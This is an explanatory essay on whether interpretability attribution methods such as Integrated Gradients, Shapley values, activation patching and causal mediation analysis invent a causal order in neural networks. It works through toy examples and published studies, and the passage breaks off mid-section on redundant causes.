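# Do attribution methods in interpretability manufacture a causal order the network lacks?

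## What causal order means in a neural network

Interpretability is the study of how trained AI models arrive at their outputs. Engineers design a neural network's training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. No one decides beforehand what any of those numbers will represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the inside of the trained network to try to recover the steps of its computation. People pursued this goal before the field had its current name. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the current search for mechanisms in language models to work in the 1990s in which researchers rewrote recurrent networks as finite automata, machines that step from one state to the next.

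The causal order of a network is which parts act on which others, and in what sequence, when it produces a given output. Attribution methods usually present this order as a chain of steps. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the name of a fictional organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". Their diagram of the computation runs from the words Digital, Analytics and Group to internal units that promote the first letter of each word, then to a unit that promotes "DAG", then to the answer. Some arrows in such a diagram represent real influences in the network, but others may be there, or look prominent, because of decisions the analysts made before drawing it. The dispute is over how much of the order in these diagrams comes from the network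 and how much from the method.

### The graph of a transformer

A network computes in layers, and the numbers at each layer are called activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this computation as a recursion. The activations at layer zero are the input, a⁽⁰⁾ = x. Each later layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), and the last layer's activations are the output. One run from input to output is a forward pass. The computation graph has a node for each part of the network and an edge wherever one part's output enters another.

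Anyone who has the weights can write down every equation in this graph. This is rare in causal research, where an epidemiologist, for example, has to argue for each arrow between smoking, income and illness. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of its parents. A trained network meets that definition as it stands, so Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls neural networks complete causal graphs.

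Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have a graph of a particular shape. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what happens next in terms of a residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every component adds its output. Each block of the model adds to it twice. A set of attention heads, working in parallel, copies information from some token positions to others. Then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the content at each position separately. Leaving out biases and normalisation, the update that Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, give for block i comes to

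xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + Σₕ Hₕ(xᵢ) + M(x′ᵢ)

where xᵢ is the stream on entering the block, Hₕ is the output of head h, M is the output of the MLP, and x′ᵢ is the stream once the heads have added to it.

Because the stream is a sum, a component in layer nine receives the output of a head in layer two as directly as that of a head in layer eight. Elhage and colleagues describe these links with "virtual weights", the product of one layer's output weights and any later layer's input weights. The input and every component therefore have edges to all components in later layers and to the output. Each head also has an edge to the MLP in its own block. For GPT-2 small, an old language model with 12 layers of 12 heads that researchers still commonly study, this gives 158 nodes and 11,611 edges. No edge in a forward pass runs back to an earlier layer, so the graph is acyclic.

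Heads and MLPs are often unhelpful choices of node, since a large component does many unrelated jobs. A finer unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the gender of a word. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat features as directions in the space of a layer's activations, which need not line up with single neurons. They trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, with some interference between them. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It offers one explanation of why a neuron in a real model often responds to several unrelated things,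 though Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of the toy result carries over.

The weights fix the causal edges among attention heads and MLPs, but an analyst who wants a causal graph with features as nodes has to estimate those features first. The residual stream has no natural axes from which to read them, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

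### What the graph leaves open

An edge means one part of the network can influence another. Whether it does on a given input depends on the weights and activations. For example, a network might have three nodes: an input A, a middle node B = max(0, A), and an output y = B − A. Edges run from A to B, from B to y, and directly from A to y through a skip connection.

When A = 2, B is 2 and y is 0. Raising A to 3 raises B to 3, and raising B by one while holding A at 2 raises y by one, so both links in the chain from A through B to y have an effect. But raising A to 3 leaves y at 0, because the skip connection subtracts exactly what the chain adds. When A = −2, B is 0 and y is 2, and small changes in A affect y only through the skip connection. The graph and the equations are the same in both cases, and a diagram showing only the chain A → B → y would mislead on either input.

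Mueller uses an example from the philosophy of causation to show that dependence along each link of a chain does not guarantee dependence from end to end. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and survives because of the ducking, yet nobody would conclude that the boulder saved the hiker's life. Mueller expects such failures to be normal in neural networks, since the number of routes between two neurons grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. The exception is a bottleneck through which all the influence has to pass, such as the entire residual stream after a layer, but that is far too coarse a node to interpret. Because Mueller argues from architecture and does not count cases, the argument gives a reason to test long chains from end to end but does not establish how many fail.

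"Order" can mean layer order or token order. Layer order runs from input to output within one forward pass. Token order runs along the text, because in the language models at issue a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Ameisen and colleagues combine the two, so a feature can take input only from features at earlier layers and at the same or earlier positions. Many pairs of features therefore have no order. For example, a feature at layer 3 on the tenth word and a feature at layer 8 on the second word cannot reach each other, so a diagram that lists one before the other adds an order the network lacks.

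Time order is different again. Attention heads in the same layer have no time order among themselves, and when a model processes a prompt, the hardware can work on all the positions in parallel. Generating text is sequential, because the model appends each new token to the text and runs another forward pass. A recurrent network is sequential by design, since it carries a state from each step to the next.

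### Interventions and the choices they require

To find out which edges matter on a given input, researchers intervene by overwriting an activation during a forward pass and letting the downstream computation continue. Geiger and colleagues define a hard intervention as one that replaces a node's function with a constant, so the node no longer depends on its parents.

Ablation is an intervention that removes a part's contribution, and no choice of replacement value is neutral. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists three in use: zero, the part's average over a dataset, and its value on a different input. In the three-node network at A = 2, setting B to zero moves y from 0 to −2, while giving B the value it would have at A = 3 moves y to +1, so the same node on the same input has measured effects of opposite sign. Using an average can also put the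 network in a state it never otherwise enters. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle, so that their average is the centre.

A baseline is the reference input or activation against which an analyst measures a contribution. The baseline matters for much of attribution, which Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe as scoring input features, training examples or internal components by their influence on an output. If the analyst compares A = 2 with a baseline of 0, the input gets no credit, since y is 0 at both values. Measured against a baseline of −1, the same input lowers y from 1 to 0.

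The cut is the analyst's decision about what counts as a node, which edges to keep, and where to open a loop. Even the size of GPT-2 small's graph depends on this decision. An attention head uses its input as queries and keys, which determine which positions it attends to, and as values, which determine what it copies. The graph has 11,611 edges if these three uses share one entry point, and 32,491 if each has its own.

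Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another, and the patching direction specifies which run receives it. Noising copies from an altered run into a normal one, and denoising does the reverse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses logic gates to show that the two can disagree. If a component C requires both A and B, noising either one has an effect, but denoising only one restores nothing. If either one is enough for C, noising only one has no effect, but denoising either one restores C. Patching direction is unrelated to an activation direction, which is a line in the space of a layer's activations that an analyst takes to carry one variable.

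### Three charges and an opposite fault

Critics can bring three different charges against the chains that these methods produce, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One criticism of attribution methods is that they invent a sequence. Integrated Gradients, a widely used method for scoring inputs, adds up the output's sensitivity to the input at a series of points between a baseline and the actual input. The computation being explained uses only the actual input, and the intermediate points are part of the analyst's procedure. Treating those points as steps in the network's computation would manufacture an order, as would numbering parallel attention heads as steps one, two and three.

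A method can also show only one of many chains that run in parallel, though every arrow it draws may be real. Elhage and colleagues showed that the output of a small transformer without MLPs, once its attention patterns are fixed, is a sum of end-to-end paths. One path runs straight from the token to the output, one runs through each head, and, with two layers, one runs through each pair of heads in successive layers. A diagram of a single path leaves out the rest of the sum, and how badly it misleads depends on what the omitted paths contribute.

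The third charge, that a method turns a loop of influence into a one-way chain, applies to networks whose parts act on each other in turn. Unrolling such a network into one copy per time step keeps the return influence, but removing an edge to break the loop discards it. The charge does not apply to a single forward pass of a transformer, which contains no loops.

Attribution methods can also make the opposite error and omit steps that the network does take. Mueller found an example in a circuit that Marks and colleagues had published for how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. The circuit contained a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no edges led into it. Their method kept only what visibly affected the final output. When Mueller reran the method with that feature's activation as the target, it found earlier steps: detectors for particular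 numbers in the first layer, for lists of numbers in the next, and for increasing sequences in the one after. Changing the target was enough to recover the missing steps, though this is a single case and Mueller labelled the features by hand.

Ameisen and colleagues report the same fault in their own graphs, which hold attention patterns fixed. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because that word came after "Aunt".

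### Three answers

Some researchers hold that the causal order exists in the network and that attribution methods recover it. The network's computational graph is known, its edges run one way, and an analyst who proposes a chain can perturb one link and check whether the next one responds. Ameisen and colleagues take a similar approach. They describe their graphs as depicting the sequences of computational steps that a more interpretable stand-in for the model performs on a prompt, and they treat each chain as a hypothesis about the original model until perturbations support it. On this view, choices of baseline and cut are sources of error to find and reduce.

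Others reply that passing such tests does not single out one circuit, the subgraph that supposedly carries out a behaviour, because many circuits pass equally well. Chen and colleagues argue this for language models, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) argues it for circuits and for the algorithms that researchers attribute to them. Chen and colleagues still call the mechanisms meaningful and causally relevant, and object only to presenting one of them as *the* mechanism behind a task. The 2025 paper does not dismiss circuits as fictions either.

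On a third view, an explanation answers whatever causal question the analyst posed, so "what is the order?" has no answer until someone specifies that question. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the quantity they are after, the interventions they allow, and the set of explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. Geiger and colleagues reach a similar view from philosophy. They argue that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which mappings between the two one allows, and that a good explanation suits the purposes of the people who use it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to declare the assumptions behind their causal claims, and found that none of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section devoted to them. They chose the papers by hand and one person did the coding, so the audit shows a habit among prominent papers but not how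 common it is in the wider field.

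## Crediting inputs along a path from a baseline

Integrated Gradients scores each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it contributed to the network's output. The scores depend on the baseline and on the path from the baseline to the actual input, which the method sets to a straight line.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to fix a problem with plain gradients. A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. The paper's example is a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient score gives x no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by one.

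Integrated Gradients looks at the whole route instead. The analyst picks a baseline x′, often a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros, and makes a series of blends between the baseline and the actual input x. The network runs on every blend, and the analyst records the gradient for each input. Averaging an input's gradients and multiplying by how far that input moved from its baseline value gives its score:

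IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α is the position along the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average gradient is 0.5. Multiplying that by the change in x, which is 2, gives a score of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 blends are usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

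The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from calculus, since adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change. Sundararajan and colleagues stated the other properties they wanted as axioms, because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution from a badly behaved model. An input that the function ignores should score zero. The scores for a weighted sum of two networks should be the same weighted sum of their scores. Two interchangeable inputs with equal values should score equally. The last axiom, implementation invariance, is that two networks that give the same output on every input should receive the same scores, however differently they compute it.

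### One product, several answers

The product f = x₁·x₂ shows how much the path matters. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output from 0 to 1. On the straight path, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which averages 0.5 along the path, so x₁ scores 0.5 and, by symmetry, so does x₂.

Now suppose the analyst moves x₁ first. While x₁ rises, the output does not change because x₂ is still 0, so x₁ gets no credit. Then x₂ rises with x₁ already at 1, and x₂ gets all the credit. Moving x₂ first reverses the result. If the baseline is (0, 1) instead, x₂ never moves, and x₁ gets all the credit.

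| Baseline | Path to (1, 1) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | both inputs together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | x₁ first | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | x₂ first | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | only x₁ moves | 1 | 0 |

Completeness holds in every row. The function multiplies the two inputs in a single step, and neither comes first, so "x₁ first" describes only the analyst's path. Starting from (0, 0), changing one input alone cannot raise the output. The increase comes from changing both inputs, but the analyst must divide it between them to satisfy completeness.

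Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a team's winnings by adding players one at a time and averaging each player's contribution over every possible order. With n inputs there are n! orders. The product has two orders, and averaging over them gives each input 0.5, the same as the straight path. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) shows that Shapley values and the straight path agree whenever a model is a sum of single-input functions and two-input products.

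In other cases, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), going from (0, 0) to (1, 3), Integrated Gradients follows the straight path and gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one method over the other. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, use the function x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ with both inputs moving from 0 to 2. Shapley values again split the credit equally, but Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101, because x₁ makes up 100 of the product's 101 factors.

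Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only single path that treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that other researchers found counterexamples, because this axiom applies only when two inputs start at the same value and end at the same value, so a path can bend in all other cases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove uniqueness from stronger sets of axioms. One set requires that converting an input from Fahrenheit to Celsius leave the scores unchanged, and another starts from the rule for dividing credit for products. Even so, they doubt that any one method is best for every purpose.

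*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) defines a family of methods with an adjustable step size, the number of inputs moved at once. Moving one input at a time and averaging over all orders gives Shapley values relative to a baseline, while moving all inputs at once gives Integrated Gradients. Every method in the family satisfies the same eight axioms, including completeness, implementation invariance and the temperature rule, so an analyst who accepts only those eight still has to choose a step size.

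*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* argues that paths that change one input at a time stray further from the training data than the straight line does, into regions where little data constrains the model's output. This is a practical reason to prefer the straight line, but it also passes through unusual inputs, such as blends of a photograph with a black image.

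### What the baseline does to image scores

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, studied baselines using Inception V4, an image classifier. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit, because the formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline, which is zero there. A baseline of any other single colour likewise gives no credit to parts of the image in that colour. In their medical example, a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but a baseline of zero would give it no importance in a model's prediction that the patient is at risk.

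Other baselines have their own biases. A blurred copy of the image gives more credit to fine detail, since smooth regions barely change when blurred. Random noise can match some pixels by chance. One remedy, expected gradients, averages the scores over many baselines, such as images drawn from the training data, but the analyst then has to choose a distribution instead of a single image.

To compare baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images, removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the output fell. Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when the researchers removed pixels by blurring them. When they instead removed a box around the centre of the highlighted area, all the baselines performed about the same and only slightly better than random scores, and the researchers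 did not name a best baseline.

These tests also depend on a baseline, because removing a pixel means replacing it with something. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (*Back to the Baseline*, 2024) ran a removal test on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 images, and found that changing the replacement value changed the methods' ranking. They proved that this can happen even for a linear model. Replacing pixels with zero makes Integrated Gradients one of the best methods, while adding uniform noise favours plain gradients.

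The choice of baseline still affects scores in recent work. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a benchmark on 500 images, where higher scores are better. Standard Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred image. Scores for a path designed to work from coarse structure to fine detail varied less, from 0.314 to 0.345.

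The effect also differs between networks, so a baseline that works well for one may be a poor choice for another. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested a variant of the method on two image models. Most results hardly changed when one constant colour replaced another. Baselines that destroyed the image's structure reduced the overlap between the highlighted region and the object by 56 to 80% on one model, but by at most 15% on the other. Uniform noise reduced the overlap by 31% on the first model and gave the best overlap on the second.

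*FRInGe* (2026) describes the usual remedies as averaging over baselines, building sets of them or weighting the candidates. Picard and colleagues instead optimise a baseline for each model, searching for an image that leaves the features in the model's second-to-last layer at zero. Other methods change the path. Guided Integrated Gradients, for example, moves only the inputs with the smallest gradients at each step. The network's gradients therefore influence which pixels change first, but this is still the order in which a procedure edits an image, and it doesn't show which layer computed what. Schut and colleagues note that nobody has proved that these altered paths satisfy any new axioms.

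New methods also tend to lead on the measures their developers report. The coarse-to-fine path had the best average on its benchmark, and Schut and colleagues' method had the best removal score on all three networks they tested. Given Picard and colleagues' result, such rankings are weak evidence that a method has found what the network uses.

### Causes in the world and causes in the model

Inputs often cause one another in the world, which raises a different question about order. Suppose a model of bike rentals receives the season and the temperature as inputs, but its formula uses only temperature. Should season get credit for the prediction because it affects temperature?

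Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, would say no to this report's question. They want to explain the algorithm, and its inputs cause its output regardless of how the things they represent are related in the world. Their example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both inputs are 0 or 1 and always match in the data. Calculating a Shapley value involves adding inputs one at a time and filling in the rest. Conditional Shapley values fill in the rest with values that fit the inputs already added, so adding x₂ = 1 first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and x₂ scores 0.25 although the function never uses it. Marginal Shapley values fill in the rest without regard to the inputs already added, so x₂ scores zero.

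Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, incorporate causal knowledge about the data into explanations by keeping only the feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned over $50,000, and placed age, sex, native country and race before features such as marital status and education. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict many of the later features.

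Adding inputs in the opposite order can help assess discrimination. In made-up college admissions data, Frye and colleagues added the applicant's department before gender. Gender then received zero credit when it affected admission only through department choice, but not when men also benefited from hidden referrals.

Frye and colleagues' experiment on brain recordings comes closest to manufacturing a sequence. A recurrent network classified one-second recordings, each with 178 time steps, by whether the person was having a seizure. Ordinary Shapley values spread the credit across the whole second. When the researchers added the steps in time order, the scores fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps. But each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of continuous activity, so its beginning is no more informative than its end, and the early steps got the credit because they were added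 first.

The scores do have a precise meaning, however, as measures of what each step adds to the ones before it. Frye and colleagues trained separate classifiers on longer and longer openings of the recordings, and their accuracy closely followed the running total of the scores. The scores are not evidence that the network reaches its decision early.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, also want to include causes in the world, but without excluding any orders. They ask how the prediction would change if someone set the season and let the temperature respond. In the bike example, this gives season credit for half of its indirect effect through temperature, while the asymmetric rule gives it credit for all of that effect.

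Their objection to the asymmetric rule uses a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent and the output is 1, each input scores 1/4. If the analyst then declares that x₁ causes x₂ with zero strength, the asymmetric scores change to 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂, even though the data and the network are the same.

Software still relies on the user for the missing causal knowledge. *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for computing Shapley values, explains that both the asymmetric and causal versions require the user to specify at least a partial order. The alternatives also have drawbacks, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out. Conditional values require a model of how the inputs relate, while Janzing and colleagues' approach runs the network on combinations of inputs it may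 never have seen, such as, in the census data, a husband who has never married.

The two camps are largely explaining different things. Frye and colleagues distinguish causal structure in the data from the model's process of prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that researchers state which kind of Shapley value they use, and describes the kind Janzing and colleagues defend as the natural one for discovering mechanisms. That kind is the relevant one for the causal order inside a network, but it gives no order among the inputs, because they all feed the same function.

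### Flat scores for time series

In a time series, earlier values help to produce later ones. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares input scores with a dependency graph to test whether the scores show which past values a forecast uses. The graph has an arrow from a past value to a forecast if the forecast still varies with that value once all the other inputs are known. The paper calls scores flat if the method computes each input's score without accounting for other inputs that may carry that input's effect.

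The proof uses two readings, x₁ and x₂, where the second depends partly on the first (x₂ = δx₁ + noise). The model f₁ = βx₂ uses only the second reading, while f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁ uses both. If x₁'s score is how far the average forecast shifts when someone learns x₁ alone, it is proportional to |βδ| for f₁ and to |βδ + γ| for f₂. When γ = −2βδ, the two scores are equal, so no threshold on that score can separate the model that uses x₁ from the one that doesn't.

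The result holds for that kind of score, but the paper extends it too far. It claims that marginal Shapley values also credit x₁ in a model like f₁. Janzing and colleagues' argument rules this out, and so do the paper's own measurements of the credit that each method gives to x₁:

| Method | f₁ (ignores x₁) | f₂ (uses x₁) | f₃ (uses x₁, with no effect on real data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, a Shapley method | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
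| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime, a Shapley method for time series | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| FIT, which fills gaps with realistic values | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP separate f₁ from f₂ correctly. ShapTime wrongly credits x₁ in f₁, and FIT misses the real dependence in f₂.

The paper counts the first two methods as failures because of f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁). The data in this case contain no noise, so x₂ always equals δx₁, the bracketed term is always zero, and f₃ matches f₁ on all real data. The paper therefore treats any credit to x₁ as an error. But f₃ does compute with x₁, and changing x₁ alone changes its output, so a score above zero correctly describes what acts on what inside the model. The definition of the graph also leaves the forecast with no arrows in this case, because each reading determines the other exactly and so adds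 nothing once the other is known.

The paper proposes replacing the list of scores with a table that has an entry for each combination of source variable, target variable and time lag. The table would record more about which past values matter to which forecasts. But all the arrows in the paper's graph run from inputs to forecasts, so even a perfect reconstruction would leave out every step the network takes in between.

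### Contrasts and sequences

Defenders of these methods reply that every causal question involves a contrast, so needing a baseline is not a flaw. Sundararajan and colleagues write that when people blame a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Janzing and colleagues say it makes sense to ask how responsible an input is only after specifying what it should have been instead. Heskes and colleagues cite psychological work on how people explain events by comparing them with something more normal.

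*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as an advantage because it clarifies the question being asked. The paper also warns that a physical system's average state may be a poor baseline if the system never enters that state.

On this view, the baselines (0, 0) and (0, 1) in the product example do not give conflicting answers. If x₂ was already 1, the change in x₁ accounts for the whole rise. But this defence covers only the choice of baseline. In the first three rows of the table, the contrast is the same, yet x₁'s credit ranges from 0 to 1. The contrast fixes only where the path starts and ends, so dividing the credit requires a further rule, which comes from the analyst's axioms or from convention.

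A list of input scores contains no internal steps, so it can't invent a sequence of them. Implementation invariance guarantees that the scores don't depend on the steps a network uses to compute its output. For every A, the small network with B = max(0, A) and y = B − A has the same output as a network that computes max(0, −A) in a single step, so Integrated Gradients gives A the same score in both. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they had not addressed how inputs interact or what logic the network uses. The method is more open to criticism for leaving out steps than for inventing them, though some researchers now apply the same integral to connections inside a network.

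Descriptions of the calculation can still lead readers to infer a sequence. The position α runs from 0 to 1, which can look like the passage of time. Sturmfels and colleagues write that users want to know "how our network got from predicting essentially nothing" at the baseline to a confident answer, but the steps between the two are 500 separate runs on blended images. A path that adds coarse shapes before fine detail could mislead in the same way, by suggesting that the network recognises shapes first.

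It is unclear how often readers mistake scores for steps. Schut and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists often misinterpreted attribution maps. That gives some reason to worry, but it does not establish that they made this particular mistake.

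## Measuring how an effect passes through one component

Input scores leave out everything between the input and the output. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect passes through one chosen part of the network, the mediator.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gave the definitions of direct and indirect effects that interpretability researchers use. In one example, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them. The aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug affects recovery both directly and through aspirin. To isolate the indirect effect, a doctor would withhold the drug but give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if they had taken the drug.

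In a network, the mediator M can be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. Let M(x) be its value on input x, and let y(x, m) be the output on input x when a researcher sets M to m. For a change from a baseline input x′ to an input x, the effects are:

total effect = y(x, M(x)) − y(x′, M(x′))

direct effect = y(x, M(x′)) − y(x′, M(x′))

indirect effect = y(x′, M(x)) − y(x′, M(x′))

In the small network with B = max(0, A) and y = B − A, raising A from 2 to 3 has a total effect of 0 on y. With B as the mediator, the direct effect is −1 and the indirect effect is +1.

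Medical researchers need assumptions to estimate these quantities because they can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug. A network can run on both inputs, so activation patching can compute the indirect effect. It runs the network on x, saves M's value, inserts that value into a run on x′, and measures the change in the output. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, note that this result is exact for a fixed input and a fixed altered version of it, but can vary considerably from one input to the next.

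Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues were the first to use mediation analysis on language models, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They studied gender bias in GPT-2 with prompts such as "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it had with "man".

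The separate effects of components did not always sum to their joint effect. In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of the individual neurons summed to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. The measure may account for some of this gap, because it is based on a ratio and ratios multiply. If two neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple it, which is an effect of 3. Vig and colleagues report that their findings also held under other measures. For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects came within about 11% of the joint effect across the GPT-2 models.

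### Causal tracing, run by run

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used mediation analysis to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle".

In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the residual stream at every token and layer. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for the words "The Space Needle", which usually stops the model from answering "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore the saved state at one token and one layer, and let the later layers compute as usual. The indirect effect of that state is how much the probability of "Seattle" rises from the second run to the third. Causal tracing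 is a form of denoising because it puts a normal activation into an altered run.

Meng and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring states in late layers at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects, which is expected because the model is about to produce its answer there.

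The researchers then restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs 1.6, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any one of the middle-layer MLPs could store a given fact equally well, and did not propose an order within those layers.

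Some cases differ from the averages. When the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name.

The results also depend on which part of the prompt the researchers change, because patching finds the components that respond to the difference between two runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates this with a prompt about the Colosseum's location. Changing "Colosseum" to "Louvre" identifies components that deal with the landmark, while changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" identifies those that determine which fact about it to recall. Patching measures no effect for a component that does the same work in both runs, no matter how much the answer depends on it.

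Meng and colleagues also found that much weaker noise made the gap between the normal and noisy runs too small to trace. But they still saw the same general pattern under several other kinds of strong noise, and in models with up to 20 billion parameters.

### How the patching direction changes the result

Suppose an output Y depends on two components, A and B, which are both 1 in the normal run and both 0 in the altered run. The table shows Y for an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one component is 1, and an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both are.

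| Gate | Normal run | Altered run | Altered run with A denoised | Normal run with A noised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both patched runs leave one component at 1 and the other at 0, so each gate gives the same Y in both runs. The measured effects differ because denoising compares that Y with the Y from the altered run, while noising compares it with the Y from the normal run. For the OR gate, A has an effect of 1 under denoising and 0 under noising. For the AND gate, these values are reversed.

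An analyst will therefore miss both inputs to the OR gate if they use only noising, and both inputs to the AND gate if they use only denoising. Which components appear in the final diagram depends on this choice as well as on the network.

The effects of denoising A and denoising B also don't sum to the total effect, which is 1 for both gates. For the OR gate, each restores the full output, so they sum to 2. For the AND gate, neither restores any of it, so they sum to 0. Pearl proved that the total effect of going from x′ to x always equals the indirect effect of that change minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here, that is what denoising A restores plus what noising B destroys, which is 1 + 0 for the OR gate and 0 + 1 for the AND gate.

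The same problem arose in dividing credit for the product x₁·x₂, which is an AND gate when each input is 0 or 1. Denoising credits a component as if it changed first, and noising credits it as if it changed last. The two agree when the components' contributions are additive, as they are in a linear network.

The components of an AND gate can also act in sequence. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the altered prompt consists of random words, denoising finds only the neuron and misses the earlier step performed by the head. Restoring the head alone fails because "Peace" is still missing, while restoring the neuron also restores the result of all the earlier steps. Noising finds the head,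 the neuron and both words.

### Redundant causes and broken chains

The OR gate is a case of overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes that are each enough to produce it. Mueller illustrates this with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still break without either one of the rocks, so removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither broke it. If two neurons are each enough to push a later neuron to its maximum, ablating them one at a time will likewise miss both.

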